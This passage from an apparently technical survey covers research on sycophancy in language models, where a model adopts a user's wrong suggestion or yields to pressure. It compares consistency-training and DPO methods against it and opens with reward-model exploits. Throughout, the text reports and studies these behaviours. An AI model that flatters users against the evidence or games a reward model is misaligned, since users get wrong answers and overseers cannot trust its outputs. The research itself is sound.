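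Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and already gets lower scores from reward models. This explains the higher confidence better than it explains the lost accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to reason.

This experiment used a plain length penalty, not one of the four approaches above. But the downstream results for those approaches are mostly win rates, answer lengths and task accuracy, which would not show a rise in unjustified confidence. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend testing each correction on at least two different starting models and reporting changes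 in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

*HARVE* (2026) offers further evidence that correcting one cue at a time is not enough. Its test set covers 13 kinds of exploit with 1,203 pairs, each containing a good answer and one written to exploit a reward model. All eight reward models tested failed badly on some of the 13 kinds. An analysis suggested that several directions in the models' internal activations together describe the weakness better than any single surface cue.

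## Language models that should ignore irrelevant text in the prompt

A user asks a language model when the Berlin Wall fell and adds, "I think it was 1991." A search tool has put two passages into the prompt, an encyclopedia entry on the Berlin Wall and an article on the Great Wall of China. The model should use the entry, ignore the article and not let the user's guess change its answer. In practice, models often adopt a user's stated view even when it is wrong. This behavior, called sycophancy, relies on an irrelevant input, much like using the picture to answer a question about sound.

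### Why relevance is harder to mark in text

Deleting a sentence from a prompt is much easier than removing a dog from a video, but deciding which sentences are irrelevant is hard. A question about barking concerns the soundtrack whatever the soundtrack contains, so its wording is enough to identify the relevant input. But whether a passage is useful depends on what it says and whether it is true. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two answers that were faithful to retrieved pages, although one page was a forum joke and the other a satirical article. It criticises methods that decide before seeing the question whether to trust the context or the model's own knowledge.

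The user's remark is harder still, because it is worthless from someone who is guessing and useful from a historian. Suppose the question has four options, the user's suggestion is right with probability $r$, and the user is equally likely to suggest each of the wrong options. If the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the remark should multiply the odds of the suggested option against each of the others by

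$$\frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 0.25$, the factor is 1, so the remark is irrelevant. At $r = 0.8$, the factor is 12, so a model that gave 1991 a probability of 1% should raise it to 11%, and a model that was unsure and gave it 20% should raise it to 75%. The right response to the remark depends on the user's reliability and the model's own confidence, neither of which can be determined from the wording of the question.

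### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Consistency training avoids the problem by treating the added text as irrelevant in every case. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a simple version, BCT. The model first answers a clean prompt $x$. The developer then adds a remark that favours one option, which gives a swapped prompt $\tilde x$, and trains the model to give the same answer $y$ as before:

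$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. Each remark favoured an option chosen at random, so some of the remarks were right.

Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. They also trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it. For "Are you sure?", it shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

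| Influence in the prompt | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Mean of all eight influences not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

BCT almost eliminated the effect of the kinds of remarks used in training and reduced the effect of most others. It did little to reduce the effect of flawed arguments, perhaps because the model copies their reasoning instead of just accepting their conclusion. It also didn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. The model had learned to ignore certain kinds of inserted text, much as Garg and colleagues' classifier had learned to ignore particular identity words.

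General ability declined only slightly. Accuracy on clean questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, no more than in the control model, and the score on an instruction-following test barely changed. However, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, because the trained model used the user's text less even though it was relevant.

### Matching activations instead of answers

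Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that works inside the network. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the activations, the vectors that the network computes for each token at each layer. With $h_{t,l}$ for the activation at token $t$ and layer $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h^{\theta}_{t,l}(\tilde x) - \mathrm{sg}\big(h^{0}_{t,l}(x)\big)\big\|^2\Big],$$

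where $h^0$ comes from the model before training and sg is a stop-gradient. The average covers only the tokens after the remark, where the two prompts have the same text.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tried overwriting the activations directly. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. This is about the best it could do. The model answers 61% of these questions correctly when the user suggests no answer, and if its errors are spread evenly over three wrong options, it would avoid any given wrong option 87% of the time.

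The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong suggestion after training. DPO used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen answer and its answer to the prompt with the remark as the rejected one.

| Model | Untuned | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 71.9% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
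| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 72.5% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 73.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT and BCT did about equally well, and neither came close to the 86% that overwriting achieved in the smallest model. DPO did best on that model but made Gemini worse. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, BCT changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points and ACT by at most 2.5. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was fine-tuned on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its own, which is a strong reason to train a model on its own answers.

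*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches attention weights instead, so that the remark doesn't change which parts of the prompt the network uses. Its penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed $\ln 2$.

### Sampled answers and the KL term

BCT looks like ordinary supervised training, but it contains a KL invariance term. Write $P$ for the starting model's distribution on the clean prompt and $Q_\theta$ for the trained model's distribution on the prompt with the remark. Then

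$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCT}} = -\sum_y P(y)\log Q_\theta(y) = \mathcal{H}(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q_\theta).$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(P)$ doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so minimising the loss minimises the divergence. The sampled answers are used only to estimate it.

Unlike MoD-DPO's invariance term, BCT takes $P$ from a frozen model. A model that gave the same answer to every question would have zero divergence from itself across prompts, but it would diverge widely from $P$. BCT therefore rules out this trivial invariance without a sensitivity term.

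Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, reversed the divergence to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_\theta\,\|\,P)$. The model in training answers the prompt with the remark, and the frozen model scores each token of that answer as if it had seen only the clean prompt. The average of

$$\sum_t \big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x) - \log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\big]$$

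over such answers is the reversed divergence.

Suppose the remark raises the probability of "1991" from 0.02 to 0.60, and the only other answer is "1989". BCT's divergence is 0.81 nats, and the reversed divergence is 1.68. If the probability without the remark had been 0.001 instead of 0.02, BCT's divergence would be 0.91 and the reversed divergence would be 3.47. The reversed form thus penalizes the model much more heavily for answers it would almost never have given without the remark.

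Across three models, Han and colleagues' method reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for supervised training. It also largely avoided the losses of ability that supervised training caused, such as a 28-point drop on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The two methods differ in both the direction of the divergence and the answers used for training, and either difference could explain the improvement. Han and colleagues' method trains on fresh answers from the current model, while the supervised version uses a fixed set from the start of training.

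### Training on relevant and irrelevant passages

None of these losses trains a model to use relevant text. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) argues for doing so. If a passage in the prompt can override what a model memorised, the model can give up-to-date answers without changes to its parameters. But retrieval systems sometimes return irrelevant passages, so the model also has to ignore those.

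*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use helpful context and ignore the rest. It uses 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added context, a misleading hint, a correct hint or an irrelevant passage. When given a misleading hint, even a strong model like GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 10.5% of the questions it had answered correctly without context.

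The training method, SCOPE, starts from questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong with a misleading one. The correct response becomes the chosen answer and the misled response becomes the rejected answer. SCOPE uses the same pair for all four versions of the prompt and averages the ordinary DPO loss over them with equal weight.

The next table gives accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The last column gives the percentage of answers correct without context that became wrong when the misleading hint was added.

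| Training | No context | Misleading | Correct hint | Irrelevant | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 69.3% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt, no training | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| DPO on misleading hints only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 70.6% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 71.6% | 20.6% |

After DPO on misleading hints alone, the model was much less accurate with a correct hint than with no hint. If it had ignored hints, its accuracy would have stayed near 70.9%. It must have learned to avoid whatever answer the hint suggested, which made sense in training, where every hint was wrong. The same training didn't have this effect on Qwen3-4B, the other model tested.

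SCOPE prevented the collapse, but it doesn't add a sensitivity test. The chosen answer is the same in all four contexts, and the model could usually find it without any of them, so a model that ignored the context could still satisfy the loss. The benefit of a correct hint over no context fell slightly, from 9.0 points to 8.0 for Llama and from 3.6 to 3.1 for Qwen. Training a model to rely on a passage would require questions it can't answer without the passage, or pairs of passages with different correct answers, like Kaushik and colleagues' revised premises.

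Adding a warning to the prompt requires no training and achieved most of SCOPE's reduction in overturned answers for both models. SCOPE's main advantage over the warning was higher accuracy in the other three conditions. Sun and colleagues used one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish between changing an answer because of pressure from the user and changing it because of evidence. If the model answers correctly and the user then suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?", the model should keep its answer. If it answers wrongly and then receives a note with real evidence, it should change its answer.

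Four open models were trained with DPO on pairs that taught resistance to pressure, acceptance of evidence, or both. The conflict between these two goals is clearest in the results for Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify. Before tuning, the model yielded to pressure in 91% of cases and corrected itself after a reference note in 80%, measured on a separate part of the dataset. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

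| DPO pairs | Yields to pressure | Accepts a reference note | Accepts the same evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training only on pressure also made the model much less willing to accept evidence. Yielding is measured on questions the model first got right, and accepting evidence on questions it first got wrong. The untuned model was right on about 63% of the questions, so training led to roughly 21 fewer bad changes of answer and 20 fewer good ones per 100 questions. Across the four models and four datasets, training on pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model accepted less evidence in at least one of the two forms, though some of these losses were only a few points. The other four cases all involved Qwen3-8B, which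 rarely yielded before training and yielded more after it.

Training on both kinds of pairs improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 cases, which is better than training on pressure alone. The other seven cases suggest that labelled examples of both behaviours don't always teach a model to tell them apart. Ma and colleagues found that yielding to pressure and accepting evidence involve many of the same network components, which may be why training one affects the other.

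*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports the same link without training any models. It compared models in their default state, with system prompts that discourage sycophancy, and, for open-weight models, with their activations directly changed. Models that adopted more of a user's wrong claims also made more use of helpful new information, with a correlation of 0.90 among the open-weight models. A lower sycophancy score may therefore mean only that a model responds less to new information, whether right or wrong.

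### When the clean answer is wrong

BCT trains a model to repeat its answer to the clean prompt, whether or not that answer is right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions. In 239 of them, the user's remark named the correct answer. Without the remark, Gemma-2-2B got 144 of those 239 wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B got 114 wrong. On the questions each model got wrong, BCT trained it to reject the correct suggestion and repeat its mistake.

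The starting model may also be sycophantic already. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, created such models by fine-tuning on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The models then also tended to confirm wrong answers. Consistency training increased this tendency by an average of 18.8 percentage points with ACT and 10.0 with BCT, although the BCT result was not statistically significant.

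Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models, whose answers to clean prompts were often already sycophantic. This doesn't fully explain their printed example, where the clean prompt just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and gives the model no suggestion to agree with. The risk of increasing sycophancy also seems to depend on a model's earlier training. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but left it almost unchanged, on average, in the instruction-tuned ones.

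### When the remark is right

Gupta and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether consistency training teaches a model to ignore useful remarks. They compared BCT, ACT, attention matching and a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model for giving the suggested answer equally often with and without the remark. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less. But on questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. The drop for correct suggestions minus the drop for wrong ones ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points across the methods.

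That comparison sets a high standard, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell from a bare "I believe it's B" whether the suggestion is right, unless it recognises the right answer when someone points it out. A fairer comparison measures how often the model follows wrong suggestions on questions it got right without a suggestion, and correct suggestions on questions it got wrong. A model could do well here by trusting its own answer when it is confident and the user's when it is not. The trained models didn't learn to do this either. Their drop in following correct suggestions was 1.10 to 1.36 times their drop in following wrong ones, except for BCT on Llama, which barely reduced the following of wrong suggestions and had a ratio of 3.55.

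The effect also depended on the remark's position. In training, every remark came before the question. When the remark came at the very end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT to be weaker against text added at the end, because its loss covers only the tokens that follow the added text. Training BCT instead with remarks in four positions made it work against remarks at the end too, but halved its benefit for Llama when the remark came first.

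Gupta and colleagues then tried to make BCT more selective by changing its target answers. One version shifted the model's clean distribution towards the suggested option, as if the user were right 80% of the time. By the formula above, this should preserve more of a remark's influence when the model is unsure. The other version used the correct answers to fix or discard bad targets. Both versions preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions than plain BCT did, but they also preserved more of the influence of wrong ones. For Gemma, the ratio of the two drops was 1.45 with the first version, 1.06 with the second and 1.26 with plain BCT. Gupta and colleagues counted a method as selective if this ratio was 0.5 or less.

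The models were small and had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason about a suggestion before accepting or rejecting it. A larger model that works through the question first might learn from the same targets to be more selective about which suggestions it accepts.
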